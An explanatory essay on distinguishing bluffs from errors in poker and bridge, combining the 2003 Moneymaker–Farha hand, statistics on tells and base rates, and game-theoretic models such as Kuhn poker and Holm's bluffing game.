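# Telling a Bluff from a Mistake: What Behaviour and Betting Reveal in Card Games and Other Games of Hidden Information

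## What a bluff, an error and a tell are

In poker, players bet on hands of cards that their opponents cannot see. A player wins the pot, meaning all the chips bet so far, either by holding the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else folds, which means giving up. A player with poor cards can therefore bluff, which means betting as if the cards were good, and may win the pot without showing them. But players also bet poor cards by mistake, because they have misread them or misjudged what they are worth, and the bet looks the same to an observer. Game theorists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how well an observer can tell a bluff from a mistake.

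One of the best-known hands in tournament poker came near the end of the 2003 World Series of Poker main event in Las Vegas. The last two of the 839 entrants were Chris Moneymaker, an accountant from Tennessee playing his first live tournament, and Sam Farha, a professional. They were playing no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up three shared cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each of these stages, and the best five-card hand wins. "No-limit" means that players may go all-in, betting everything they have, whenever they act.

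Card Player's *Hand History Time Capsule* lists the cards, and the same magazine's *Small Ball, the Bluff, and the Boom* gives the chip counts. Moneymaker held K♠ 7♥ and Farha Q♠ 9♥. The flop of 9♠ 6♠ 2♦ gave Farha a pair of nines, and neither player bet. The turn was the 8♠, which left Moneymaker one card short of a flush (five cards of one suit) and of a straight (five in sequence). Farha bet 300,000, Moneymaker raised to 800,000 and Farha called. The river, the 3♥, improved neither hand. Moneymaker had only king-high, without even a pair, and went all-in. Farha asked aloud whether Moneymaker had missed his flush, thought for some minutes, and folded the winning hand.

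Farha could explain that bet in three ways. Moneymaker might have had a flush or a straight and wanted a call. He might have had nothing and wanted a fold. Or he might have had nothing without knowing it. If he had looked at his cards once and misremembered the seven as a spade, then with three spades on the table he would have thought he had a king-high flush. That was one of the best hands available, and he would have made the same bet.

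### Cards that nobody sees

"Everybody thought Chris had a big hand," the tournament's publicity director, Nolan Dalla, recalls in Grantland's *When We Held Kings*, an oral history of the event. People in the room learned otherwise only because a television worker, the only person allowed to watch the cameras trained on the players' private cards, gave the secret away.

Without that camera, Moneymaker would never have had to tell anyone. The tournament's later rules, WSOP (2023), require a winner to show their cards unless every other player has folded. The current rules of the poker tournament trade association, Poker TDA (2026), let a player who calls a bet on the river insist on seeing the bettor's hand, "the hand they paid to see", but a player who folds has no such right. Henry Orenstein, who invented the hole-card camera, told Grantland that he got the idea from a broadcast in the early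 1980s in which six hands in a row ended without a call, so viewers never found out what had happened.

Most poker hands end without a showdown, the final stage, when the remaining players reveal their cards. *Statistical Analysis of Texas Hold'Em* (Hope, Mizelle and McCulloch, 2009), written under contract to the company that supplied the data, examined about 103 million hands played for money on the website PokerStars and found that 75.7% had no showdown. At full-size no-limit tables, the share of hands reaching a showdown fell from 26.1% at the lowest stakes to 9.9% at the highest. The revealed hands are also not a fair sample of all hands, because they come from bets that somebody chose to call, and a bluff that works usually leaves no evidence that it was a bluff.

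Even seeing all the cards may not be enough to identify a bluff, because an observer also needs to know what the player intended. The website's log includes the private cards of players who folded. In one sample hand that Hope and colleagues print, a player won with a pair of twos after several better hands had folded. The log records the cards and the result, but not whether the winner was bluffing, believed the twos were ahead, or had misread the hand.

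### Bluffs, value bets and errors

A bluff is a bet or claim made by someone who knows their hand is weak and wants others to think it is strong. A value bet is a bet with a strong hand, in the hope that someone with a weaker hand will call. Moneymaker made a value bet against Phil Ivey earlier in the tournament, holding an ace and a queen when the flop brought two more queens. He told Grantland he kept the bet small because "I didn't want to run people off".

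An error is a move that results from misreading the hand, slipping in carrying out the move, or misjudging what the move is worth. The imagined seven of spades is a misreading. Dan Harrington, who finished third in 2003, was exhausted by the time he made his slip. He had decided to bet 75,000, which he still thinks was the right amount, but could not work out how to make it from a pile of chips worth 25,000 each. Poker TDA has a rule for another slip, in which a player bets and then throws the cards away, thinking the hand is won and forgetting that an opponent is still in it. A player who misjudges a move reads the cards correctly and does what they intended, but the intention was poor, as when they bet a middling pair for value and only better hands will call.

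The rules of bridge make the same distinction. Bridge players compete in partnerships, and before play they make calls that describe their hands to their partners while the opponents listen. *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* (World Bridge Federation, 2017) defines a psychic call as "a deliberate and gross misstatement" of high cards or suit length. Guidance from Bridge Club Live (2020) adds two related terms, "deviation" for a deliberate but minor misstatement and "mis-bid" for an inadvertent one. A psychic call and a mis-bid can involve the same call and the same cards, and differ only in whether the player meant to misstate the hand.

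Researchers who study poker-playing programs have had to decide whether to keep that word. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) ran a tournament among seven language models (programs that produce text), which wrote out their reasoning before acting. The researchers could not tell from the bets alone whether an aggressive bet with a poor chance of winning was intentional or accidental, so they had a separate language model judge that from the written reasoning.

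Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, left intention out. They studied two programs playing a simplified poker with one private card each, and their formal definition of a bluff has two conditions:

- s(h) < E[s(h′)]: the strength of the hand actually held, h, is lower than the average strength an observer would expect after seeing the action.
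- u(h, a) > u(h, passive): the aggressive action a has a higher expected payoff than checking (declining to bet) or calling.

This definition works for programs whose intentions nobody can inspect, but it gives odd results for people. A player who misread the seven of hearts could meet both conditions and so count as bluffing, while someone who knowingly made a terrible bluff would not count because the bluff would fail the payoff condition.

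### A bluff can be a mistake

The payoff condition describes a sound move, one that does better on average than the alternatives, whatever the player had in mind. For a bet B into a pot P, with a hand that can win only if the opponent folds, the average result is f × P − (1 − f) × B, where f is the chance of a fold. This is positive when f is greater than B / (P + B).

In the Moneymaker hand, the pot before the all-in was about 1.81 million chips and Farha had about 2.8 million left. Moneymaker was therefore risking 2.8 million to win 1.81 million, and the bluff had to work about 61% of the time to break even. He thought it would, because Farha had just turned down an even split of the prize money, and a player that sure of being better would not want to risk elimination on one hand. But Moneymaker misjudged Farha's cards, expecting a weaker pair or a draw with the ace of spades, and Farha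 says he had planned to call exactly this bet. "It was the worst bluff of the year," Farha told Grantland, "but it worked for one reason: I bluffed myself out." The professional Erik Seidel called it a great play. Card Player later asked whether the line was "fundamentally sound" and left the answer to its readers.

The fold does not settle the matter, because a single fold is compatible with a fold rate of 80% or of 20%. Judging moves by their results is a problem throughout poker. Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues (2020), in *Poker as a Domain of Expertise*, simulated 900 equally skilled players over 200,000 hands each. The expected winnings were about €6,000 per player, but the luckiest finished more than €15,000 ahead and the unluckiest about €5,000 behind. They also cite an analysis of 456 million online hands in which skill began to outweigh chance only after about 1,500 hands. An error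 can also lead to a win. Moneymaker told CNN (2021) that entering the online qualifier that led to the $2.5 million first prize was "a complete mistake", since he had thought he was playing for cash.

A bet with a weak hand can therefore be intended as a bluff or not, and in either case it can be sound or unsound.

| Bet with a weak hand | Sound: gains on average | Unsound: loses on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
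| **Bluff:** the player knows the hand is weak | Jamie Gold, 2006: bets 800,000 into a pot of 2.3 million with 3-2, after both opponents have checked twice | Amir Vahedi, 2003: keeps betting into Farha, who has three nines, and loses most of a leading stack |
| **Not a bluff:** the player thinks the hand is strong, or did not mean to make the bet | Imagined: a player takes the seven of hearts for a spade and goes all-in against someone who folds often enough | Imagined: the same misreading, against someone who calls with any pair |

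The placements in the top row are judgements, and the evidence for Gold's is stronger than for Vahedi's. Gold's bet, which Card Player describes, needed to win the pot only about 26% of the time, and he was representing a queen or jack on a board of two queens and two jacks. Dalla calls Vahedi's bluff "ridiculous", but Harrington is kinder. He says that theorists of tournament payouts would disagree with it, but that Vahedi had picked a flop that was unlikely to have helped an opponent, and that success would have given him a good chance of winning the event. Moneymaker's bluff is also in the top row, but people still dispute which column it belongs in, even though both hands and both players' accounts are now public.

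### Cues, tells and the odds

A cue is any observable behaviour that might differ between deceptive and honest acts, such as a long pause, a shaking hand or looking away. Looking away is a popular cue, but a weak one. A tell is a cue that reveals something about a player's hidden cards. A false tell is a cue that a player fakes to mislead anyone watching.

A cue is a tell only if it differs between bluffs and strong hands. In the 2006 women's championship, according to Card Player, Shawnee Barton bluffed with a ten and a seven, and a dealer said afterwards that her pounding heart and heaving stomach had given her away. Barton wore a baggy outfit for the rest of the tournament, which was probably wise. But the dealer's remark is weak evidence of a tell, because a big pot can make anyone's heart pound and nobody reported how Barton breathed with a strong hand.

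Bayes' rule puts numbers on the comparison. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a bluff after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The base rate is the share of bets that are bluffs, and it gives the odds of a bluff before anyone sees a cue. The likelihood ratio is the cue's rate among bluffs divided by its rate among honest bets. Suppose 10 of 30 bets are bluffs, so the odds are 1 to 2. If the cue appears in 60% of bluffs and 30% of honest bets, the likelihood ratio is 2, and multiplying the odds by 2 makes them 2 to 2, or even. They are even because the cue appears in 6 of the 10 bluffs and 6 of the 20 honest bets.

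Farha had to risk 2.8 million to win 4.6 million, so he needed to be ahead about 38% of the time to justify a call. If the chance of a bluff was one in three, he should fold. The cue raised that chance to about one in two, which was enough to call. If the base rate had been one in ten, the same cue would have raised the chance of a bluff to only 18%.

The arithmetic so far has left out errors, which make tells harder to interpret. Some tells come from the strain of knowing one's hand is weak. A player who mistakes a weak hand for a strong one has no reason to show that strain, and should look like someone making a value bet. A tell of this sort therefore reveals what the player believes about the cards.

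The research often uses effect size d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individuals vary). If bluffs and honest bets are equally common and a behaviour follows a bell curve in both, an observer using that behaviour alone can guess right about 54% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 69% when d is 1. Chance accuracy is how often someone would guess right without any information. It is 50% when half the bets are bluffs, but when only a third are bluffs, someone who always says "strong hand" is right 67% of the time.

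Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than false, regardless of how many are actually true. A judge who calls 70% of statements true at random will correctly identify 70% of the truths and 30% of the lies, which can be mistaken for skill at recognising honesty.

### When the difference matters

For Farha's decision on the river, it hardly mattered whether Moneymaker was bluffing or had misread the seven. A pair of nines beats king-high either way, so Farha could add the chance of a bluff to the chance of a mistake and compare the total with 38%. The difference can matter when there is still betting to come, because a player who knows the hand is weak will usually fold to a raise, and one who thinks it is a flush will not.

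Bluffs and mistakes also differ in what the player does in later hands. A player who has bluffed once may do it again in similar situations, perhaps on purpose. A player who misread a card will probably look more carefully. Bad judgement tends to persist until somebody points it out, so an opponent who bets too much on middling pairs tonight will probably do the same tomorrow, without meaning to deceive anyone.

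The difference between a bluff and an error also matters when assigning blame. A bluff in poker is legal and mostly admired, and bridge allows its equivalent, the psychic call, provided it surprises the caller's partner as much as the opponents. When a player's cards do not match the call, the director has to find out why. NSWBA's *They haven't got what they promised (Part 1)* (2015), guidance from the bridge association of New South Wales, treats the partner's ignorance as the most important factor when the mismatch was deliberate. Poker is stricter about what players say at the showdown. The cards decide the pot whatever anyone says, but under Poker TDA rules a player who deliberately misstates a hand may face a penalty. An official applying that rule has to decide whether someone who announced a flush and turned over four spades was lying or had miscounted.

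## Game theory: what a well-judged bet reveals

Mathematicians have used game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to work out how often a good poker player should bluff. Their answer limits what an opponent can learn from a bet. John von Neumann analysed simplified forms of poker as early as 1926, and published the work with Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's two motives for bluffing, which are "the desire to give a (false) impression of strength in (real) weakness" and the desire to seem weak when strong. Players who sometimes bluff get more calls when they have a good hand, because opponents cannot safely fold every time.

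### Why honest betting earns less

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, give an example from five-card stud, in which each player ends up with four cards face up and one face down. One player shows 5♦ 6♠ 7♦ 8♥. The opponent shows a pair of kings and has checked. If the first player's hidden card is a four or a nine, the hand is a straight and wins. With any other card it loses, whatever the opponent has face down. Only the first player knows whether the hand is a straight.

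Suppose each player has put one chip in the pot, the first player may bet two more, and both think the chance of a straight is one in four. The table shows the first player's average result in chips.

| First player's plan | Opponent always folds to a bet | Opponent always calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet only with the straight | −0.50 | 0 |
| Bet with everything | +1.00 | −1.50 |
| Bet with the straight, and with one losing hand in six | −0.25 | −0.25 |

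If the first player bets only with the straight, an opponent who knows this will fold to every bet, and the first player will lose half a chip a hand. If the first player bets with everything, an opponent who knows this will always call, and the first player will lose even more. Bluffing with one losing hand in six limits the loss to a quarter of a chip a hand, whatever the opponent does. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) gives the same bluffing rate for a pot-sized bet when the bettor has a one-in-four chance of holding the better hand.

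This argument for bluffing does not depend on players being nervous or reading faces. The first player could roll a die to choose which losing hands to bet, and could even announce this plan beforehand, because an opponent who knew it would still do no better by calling than by folding. Only the hidden card and the result of the roll have to stay secret.

### How often to bluff and how often to call

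The same reasoning works for any pot P and bet b on the last round of betting, when the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser. An opponent who calls risks b to win P + b, the pot and the bet together. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding do equally well when

q × (P + b) = (1 − q) × b, which gives q = b / (P + 2b).

To avoid being exploited, a bettor must bluff at exactly the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for the opponent. The opponent should always call if bluffs are more common than this and always fold if they are rarer.

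The opponent also has to decide how often to call. By the same arithmetic as for Moneymaker's all-in, a bluff breaks even when it works b / (P + b) of the time. To make bluffing worth neither more nor less than giving up, the opponent should fold exactly that often and call the remaining share, c:

c = 1 − b / (P + b) = P / (P + b).

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The bettor chooses how often to bluff, and the opponent how often to call, so that the other has nothing to gain by switching. Ferguson and Ferguson call this method the indifference principle. If the opponent calls less often than the equilibrium frequency, the bettor gains by bluffing with every losing hand, and if the opponent calls more often, bluffing becomes unprofitable.

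| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets the opponent calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The whole pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2.8 million into 1.81 million (Moneymaker's all-in) | 38% | 39% |

The share of bluffs rises with the size of the bet but always stays below half. As long as the straight was not too likely to begin with, the calling rate depends only on the pot and the bet. With a pot-sized bet, if the bettor has the winner more than two-thirds of the time, even betting every losing hand would produce too few bluffs to make calling worthwhile. The bettor should then always bet and the opponent should always fold.

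These shares are the base rates of bluffing. An opponent facing a pot-sized bet from an equilibrium player knows that one such bet in three is a bluff but cannot tell from the betting whether this one is. Calling and folding also have the same expected value for the opponent, so even a slightly informative cue could make one choice better, at least until the bettor finds out about it.

A player can spoil this by betting different amounts with different hands. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished analysis by Cutler in which the bettor could choose any amount up to a limit. The best plan was to bet the maximum with both winning hands and bluffs. Moneymaker's small bet against Ivey, made to keep weaker hands in, is risky by this standard. If he bet small only when he was strong, an attentive opponent could learn to fold to small bets.

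### Which hands to bluff with

In the stud hand every losing card was equally bad, so it did not matter which ones the player bet. Real hands come in many strengths. Von Neumann represented them by giving each player a random number between 0 and 1, with the higher number winning. Each player puts in a compulsory stake, or ante, of one chip. The first player then checks or bets a fixed amount. If the first player bets, the second player calls or folds.

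Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve the game for a bet of two chips, the size of the pot. The first player should bet with numbers above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with everything in between. The second player should call with numbers above 5/9. The strong bets cover 2/9 of all hands and the bluffs 1/9, so a third of the bets are bluffs, as the formula requires.

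It makes sense to bluff with the very worst hands because they are the least likely to win if the player checks. A bluffer expects to lose if the opponent calls, so the strength of the hand makes little difference after a bet. It matters much more after a check, when both players show their cards and a middling hand often wins. Bluffing with a middling hand gives up that chance. The worst hands still have a small chance of winning after a check, so the second player calls with only 4/9 of all hands, slightly less than the half that the formula gives for a bettor with no such chance.

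Dreef (2005), in *Skill and strategy in games*, converted von Neumann's numbers into real five-card hands, dealing each player from a separate deck. With a bet of one chip into a pot of two, the first player should bluff with Q-7-5-4-3 or worse, and bet for value with a pair of eights with 9-6-2 or better. The second player should call with A-Q-8-6-3 or better, which means sometimes calling without a pair, as few beginners would willingly do.

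Dreef also calculated how a beginner would do who never bluffs and bets only with a pair of jacks or better, roughly the best fifth of all hands. Against an equilibrium opponent, this imagined beginner wins about 0.081 chips a hand, while an equilibrium player in the same seat wins 0.1. Slightly more than half the difference comes from never bluffing, and the rest from checking hands that were good enough to bet.

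The penalty is small only because the equilibrium opponent keeps calling as though the beginner might be bluffing. An opponent who noticed that the beginner never bluffs would call with only about the top 15% of hands, and the beginner would then lose about 0.005 chips a hand. No player who bets only good hands, however many of them, can profit in this game against an opponent who adjusts like this, so the first player's whole advantage depends on bluffing.

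Guazzini and Vilone tried to show that players could arrive at bluffing without any theory. They simulated four players that started by folding, calling and raising at random, then made each action more or less likely according to how much it had won or lost. After 2,000 hands, the simulated players raised more with high hands than with low ones. They also raised with middling hands at some pot sizes where the researchers expected them not to, which the researchers interpreted as bluffing. The pattern recurred in repeated runs, but it is weak evidence of bluffing because it could be a side effect of the learning process, and because middling hands are the wrong ones to bluff with in von Neumann's game.

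### Kuhn's three-card game

The most useful example for telling bluffs from errors is a game small enough to solve by hand. Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) describes a game with a three-card deck. Kuhn numbered the cards 1, 2 and 3, but later writers usually call them the jack, queen and king. Each player antes one chip and gets one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player checks or bets one chip, and neither player can ever raise. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can bet, and the first then calls or folds. If both players check, they go straight to a showdown.

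A player with the king should obviously never fold, and one with the jack should never call. For the other decisions, Kuhn found a family of equally good strategies for the first player, one for each number a from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| King | Bet with probability 3a | Call | Bet | Call |
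| Queen | Check | Call with probability a + 1/3 | Check | Call with probability 1/3 |
| Jack | Bet with probability a | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 | Fold |

Suppose the second player has the queen and the first player bets. The first player is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king, but bets the jack with probability a and the king with probability 3a. The share of bets that are bluffs is therefore a / (a + 3a), or one in four, for any a above zero. The formula for a half-pot bet gives the same answer.

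A second player who folds the queen loses the ante of one chip. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, so it also loses one chip on average. Even though the player with the queen knows the rules, the other player's strategy and the exact odds, they have no reason to prefer either choice.

A player holding the jack is in a similar position. When the first player bets the jack, the second player has the king half the time and always calls, and has the queen the other half and calls a third of the time. The second player therefore calls two-thirds of these bets, which is again the half-pot figure. The bluff loses two chips when the second player calls and wins one when the second player folds, for an average loss of one chip, the same as checking and folding. At equilibrium, then, bluffing with the jack gains nothing over checking and folding it. Bluffing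 helps the first player win more with kings, because a second player who never had to worry about jacks would never call with a queen.

On average, the first player wins 7/6 of a chip with the king, loses 1/3 with the queen and loses 1 with the jack. Across all three cards, that is an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first.

Kuhn's game also shows that good players don't always have to bluff. If a is 0, the first player never opens with a bet, and does just as well. The second player still has to bluff with a third of jacks after a check. When Kuhn made the bet larger than the ante, the first player's opening bluffs disappeared. With larger bets, a first player holding a king earns more by checking and waiting for the second player to bluff. If the first player never opens by betting a king, the second player has no reason to believe that an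 opening bet with a jack is a strong hand.

When the bet is twice the ante, nobody bluffs. A bet of that size equals the pot, so a bluff must succeed half the time to break even. A player with the jack faces the king half the time, and an opponent with the king always calls, so the bluff would break even only if the opponent always folded the queen.

### Why betting the queen is an error

A first player who opens with a queen is probably making a mistake. The opponent holds either the king and will call, or the jack and will fold. The bet wins one chip from the jack's holder, who would have lost at least that chip anyway, and loses two to the king's holder, for an average loss of half a chip. Checking the queen loses only a third of a chip on average, because the second player sometimes bluffs with the jack and the first player can win an extra chip by calling. Betting therefore loses an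 extra sixth of a chip on average.

In their paper on von Neumann's game, Ferguson and Ferguson define a mistake in a way that covers this bet. A strategy is a mistake if some optimal strategy for the opponent wins more against it, on average, than against a player who makes no mistakes. The definition depends only on the play, so betting the queen is a mistake whether the player hopes a king will fold, hopes a jack will call, or has mistaken the queen for a king.

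The second player sees only a one-chip bet, the same as when someone bets a king or bluffs with a jack. A player holding a jack folds and never finds out which card the bettor held. The mistake is also hard for the bettor to notice, because half of these bets win the pot at once.

If the second player calls with the king, the bettor's queen is revealed. A queen is more revealing than a jack because an equilibrium player sometimes bets the jack but never the queen, so seeing a queen at the showdown is a sign that the bettor is not playing an equilibrium strategy. Middling hands are also better evidence of an error than bad ones in von Neumann's game, where an equilibrium player never makes a pot-sized bet with the middle two-thirds of hands.

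### Novices among the experts

The calculations so far assume an opponent who plays well, but a second player facing strangers cannot assume that. Suppose 80% of first players follow Kuhn's equilibrium with a = 1/3, so they always bet the king and bet the jack a third of the time. The other 20% are novices who bet every card without considering its value. Take 300 deals in which the second player holds the queen, so the first player always has a jack or a king.

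| First players | Deals | Bets with the king | Bets with the jack | Checks with the jack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium players | 240 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Novices | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 70 | 80 |

Of the 220 bets, 70 are weak, or about 32%. If all the players followed the equilibrium strategy, the figure would be 25%, the break-even point for a call. The second player should now call every time with the queen, which would gain 60 chips over the 220 bets compared with always folding. Calling at the equilibrium rate, a third of the time, would gain only 20.

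Of the 70 weak bets, 40 are bluffs and 30 come from novices betting blindly. So even after the second player has called and seen a jack, there is about a 43% chance that the bet was a mistake. This follows from Bayes' rule, applied here to types of player instead of cues. Equilibrium players outnumber novices by 4 to 1 before the deal, but novices are three times as likely to bet a jack, so seeing one lowers the odds that the bettor is an equilibrium player to 4 to 3.

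A showdown is usually the best evidence anyone gets in poker, but here it shows which card the player held and not why they bet it. The reason matters for later deals, because an observer who took every revealed jack for a clever bluff would overestimate three in seven of these players.

The equilibrium players may adjust too. If second players start calling every bet with a queen, every bluff with a jack loses two chips, so good players should bluff less. In this population, they can bring the share of weak bets back to 25% by betting one jack in six instead of one in three. The weak bets then consist of 20 bluffs from the equilibrium players and 30 blind bets from the novices, which means 60% of them are errors. Because the overall mixture of strong and weak bets is exactly what it would be if everyone played perfectly, an observer who counted only strong and weak cards could not detect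 the novices.

### Opponents who fold or call too much

The formulas give the right bluffing rate against an opponent who could take advantage of any other rate. Real opponents often do not take advantage, and real players' betting departs from equilibrium in many ways. If the second player in Kuhn's game always folds the queen, betting the jack loses an average of half a chip while checking it loses one chip, so the first player should bluff with every jack. If the second player always calls with the queen, the first player should never bluff.

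A bet with the queen can also be a value bet. If second players call with the jack more than a third of the time, and otherwise play as before, the first player does better to bet the queen than to check it. So a first player who bets and then shows a queen has departed from equilibrium, but this may be an error or a good player's response to an opponent's errors. To tell which, we need to know how the opponent has been playing, or at least how the bettor thinks the opponent has been playing.

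Real poker also differs from these models in ways unrelated to the players' skill. In their paper on the endgame, Ferguson and Ferguson point out that the chance of a straight in the stud hand depends on three earlier rounds of betting, and that it would be remarkable if both players estimated it the same way. The opponent's hidden card also affects the estimate. In most poker hands, nobody is certain of winning or losing while there are cards still to come. *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values*, by Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel, adds some of this uncertainty through a weighted coin toss at the showdown, which sometimes gives the pot to the lower hand.

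The available bet sizes also affect whether a player's hand determines the action. In von Neumann's game, the first player always bluffs with the lowest hands, so someone who knew the card would know the action. In *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, Norman shows that this equilibrium disappears once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and gives a solution in which the player bluffs at random with low hands. Two equally good players could then hold the same poor hand, and one could bluff while the other checked.

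All these games have two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Both conditions are needed to guarantee that a good strategy is safe even when the opponent knows it. At a table of nine, two players' mistakes can hurt a third player who has made none.

Even in Kuhn's small game, a player who bets every jack may be a novice or a good player who has noticed that the opponent always folds queens. The novice also bets queens, while the good player checks them. The novice's queen is shown only if the opponent holds the king and calls, but the good player's can also be shown against a jack, when both players check.

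## Game theory: what a tell is worth once players know about it

An opponent can gain from even a weak tell against a bettor who plays an equilibrium strategy. The gain depends on how strong the tell is and whether the bettor knows the opponent is using it.

### The price of a weak tell

Suppose a bettor plays an equilibrium strategy, never adapts it, and always bets the size of the pot. Calling wins twice the original pot against a bluff and loses an amount equal to the original pot against a strong hand. If the chance of a bluff is x, calling therefore gains an average of 3x − 1 times the original pot.

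The cue in the earlier example appears with 60% of bluffs and 30% of strong hands. Seeing it raises x from one in three to one in two, which makes a call worth half the pot. The cue appears with 40% of all bets, and the opponent can fold to the rest at no cost, so the tell is worth 20% of the pot per bet faced.

Most cues are far weaker. Experiments on lying have found differences in gaze of around d = 0.03. If looking away follows a bell curve and the observer sets the cutoff midway between the averages for bluffs and strong hands, 50.6% of bluffs and 49.4% of strong hands fall on the suspicious side of it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Seeing the cue raises the chance of a bluff from 33.3% to 33.9%, and a call gains $1.60 on average when the pot is $100.

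That gain disappears if 32.8% of the bettor's bets are bluffs instead of 33.3%, and at 30% each call based on the cue loses about 8% of the pot. With the stronger cue, calling at least breaks even as long as 20% or more of bets are bluffs. If this particular player looks away slightly more with good hands, the observer loses about as much as they hoped to win. They are unlikely to find out, because they would have to see roughly 14,000 bluffs and 14,000 strong hands to distinguish such a small difference from chance. For the stronger cue, they would need about 20 of each.

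Errors also make a tell less valuable. Suppose that 100 of 300 bets are weak, but 40 of those come from players who wrongly think their hands are strong, so they show the stronger cue only 30% of the time. The cue now appears with 36 bluffs, 12 errors and 60 strong hands. The chance that a bet with the cue is weak falls from 50% to 44%, and the gain from a call falls from half the pot to a third. The cue still helps a little to separate bluffs from errors, because errors make up 25% of the weak bets that show it and 54% of those that don't.

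### Holm's bluffing game

Bettors who know about a tell will change how they play. Holm (2004), in *Detection Biases in Bluffing*, studies this in a game even simpler than Kuhn's, which works as follows with a playing card:

1. The sender looks at a card, which is equally likely to be red or black.
2. The sender tells the observer a colour, truthfully or not.
3. If the claim is a lie, the observer sees a signal with probability p. The signal never accompanies a true claim, so it proves a lie.
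4. The observer guesses whether the claim is true, and wins a point if the guess is right. Otherwise the sender wins the point.

The signal could be a blush or a tic. The sender knows how often it happens but cannot control it.

Let L be the share of claims that are lies. After the observer has picked out the exposed lies, L(1 − p) lies and 1 − L truths remain. If one group were larger, the observer could guess that way every time, so the sender has to make them equal:

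L(1 − p) = 1 − L, which gives L = 1 / (2 − p).

The observer always guesses "lie" after a signal. Without one, the observer must guess "lie" (1 − p) / (2 − p) of the time, so that lying and telling the truth earn the sender the same average score. The observer then wins 1 / (2 − p) of the points, which is also the share of lies.

| Chance that a lie is exposed (p) | Sender lies | Observer guesses "lie" when there is no signal | Observer wins |
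| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9% | 91% |

So the better the observer is at detecting lies, the more the sender lies. If p is 0.5 and the sender keeps lying half the time, 150 of 300 claims are lies and 75 of those are exposed. That leaves 150 truths and 75 lies without a signal, so the absence of a signal is evidence of honesty. An observer who believes every claim without a signal is right 225 times out of 300, counting the exposed lies. If the sender lies 200 times instead, 100 lies are exposed, and the other 200 claims are 100 truths and 100 lies. The observer can only guess at those, and is right 200 times in all. The sender still does worse than with no signal, but better than by lying half the time.

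A signal that sometimes confirms a true claim has the opposite effect, making the sender tell the truth more often. If both kinds of signal exist, the sender more often makes whichever kind of claim, true or false, the observer is better at recognising. The published version, *Truth and Lie Detection in Bluffing* (Holm, 2010), extends the results to games in which the two states are not equally likely or the prizes differ.

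Real senders have not behaved this way. *Biases in Bluffing* (Holm 2004), an earlier version of the paper, includes an experiment in which 42 economics students played face to face with real cards, for about $2 a round. Of the 210 claims, 137 were true, so the observers could have won 65% of the rounds by believing every claim. They guessed "true" only 46% of the time and won 47.6% of the rounds. The senders' honesty would fit a game with a truth signal, but in such a game the observers should have won more than half the rounds. Nobody told the players that any signal existed, so the experiment tests whether people act as if faces give something away, not how they respond to a known tell.

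### When a tell makes people bluff less

Holm's sender has no safe choice, because telling the truth also loses if the observer believes it. But a poker player with a weak hand can give up and lose nothing more, which changes the result. With a pot-sized bet, bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls half of all bluffs.

Suppose a cue appears with 20% of bluffs and never with strong hands. The opponent calls whenever it appears, but that catches only a fifth of the bluffs, so the opponent must also call some bets without the cue. Those calls are worthwhile only if at least one in three of the bets without the cue is a bluff. The bettor can therefore bluff more often, and bluffs rise from 33% to 38% of all bets.

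The 60%-and-30% cue has the opposite effect. The opponent can catch half the bluffs by calling five times in six when the cue appears and folding whenever it doesn't. Only the bets with the cue then need to be one-third bluffs, so the bettor should bluff with one bet in five overall.

Either way, the tell still helps the opponent, who calls fewer strong hands. With the stronger cue, the opponent calls only 25% of them instead of 50%, which costs the bettor a quarter of the pot per strong hand. A bettor who ignored the tell would lose 30% of the pot per strong hand, counting the losses on bluffs. Knowing about the tell therefore saves a bettor who can't hide it only 5% of the pot per strong hand.

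Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find a similar pattern in a model of a lie detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Making the detector more accurate increases lying when it catches few lies, because a claim that passes becomes more persuasive, but deters lying when it already catches many. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) finds that senders behave more honestly when the detector is aggressive than when it is conservative.

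An observer may also gain nothing from detecting lies. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender commits to a rate of lying in advance. The example is a politician who always wants war, facing voters who want it only when it is justified. Suppose war is justified in 100 cases out of 300, and voters support it if the chance that it is justified is at least even. Without fact-checking, the politician can win support for war in the 100 justified cases and in 100 of the others. If fact-checkers expose one lie in five, the politician lies in 125 cases. The fact-checkers expose 25 of these lies, leaving 100 undetected, so the voters are no better off than before. Better detection helps the voters only once fact-checkers expose more than half of all lies, because the politician then has no more cases to lie about. Min and Ederer contrast this with a 2018 model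 by Dziuda and Salas, in which the sender makes no commitment and detection reduces lying.

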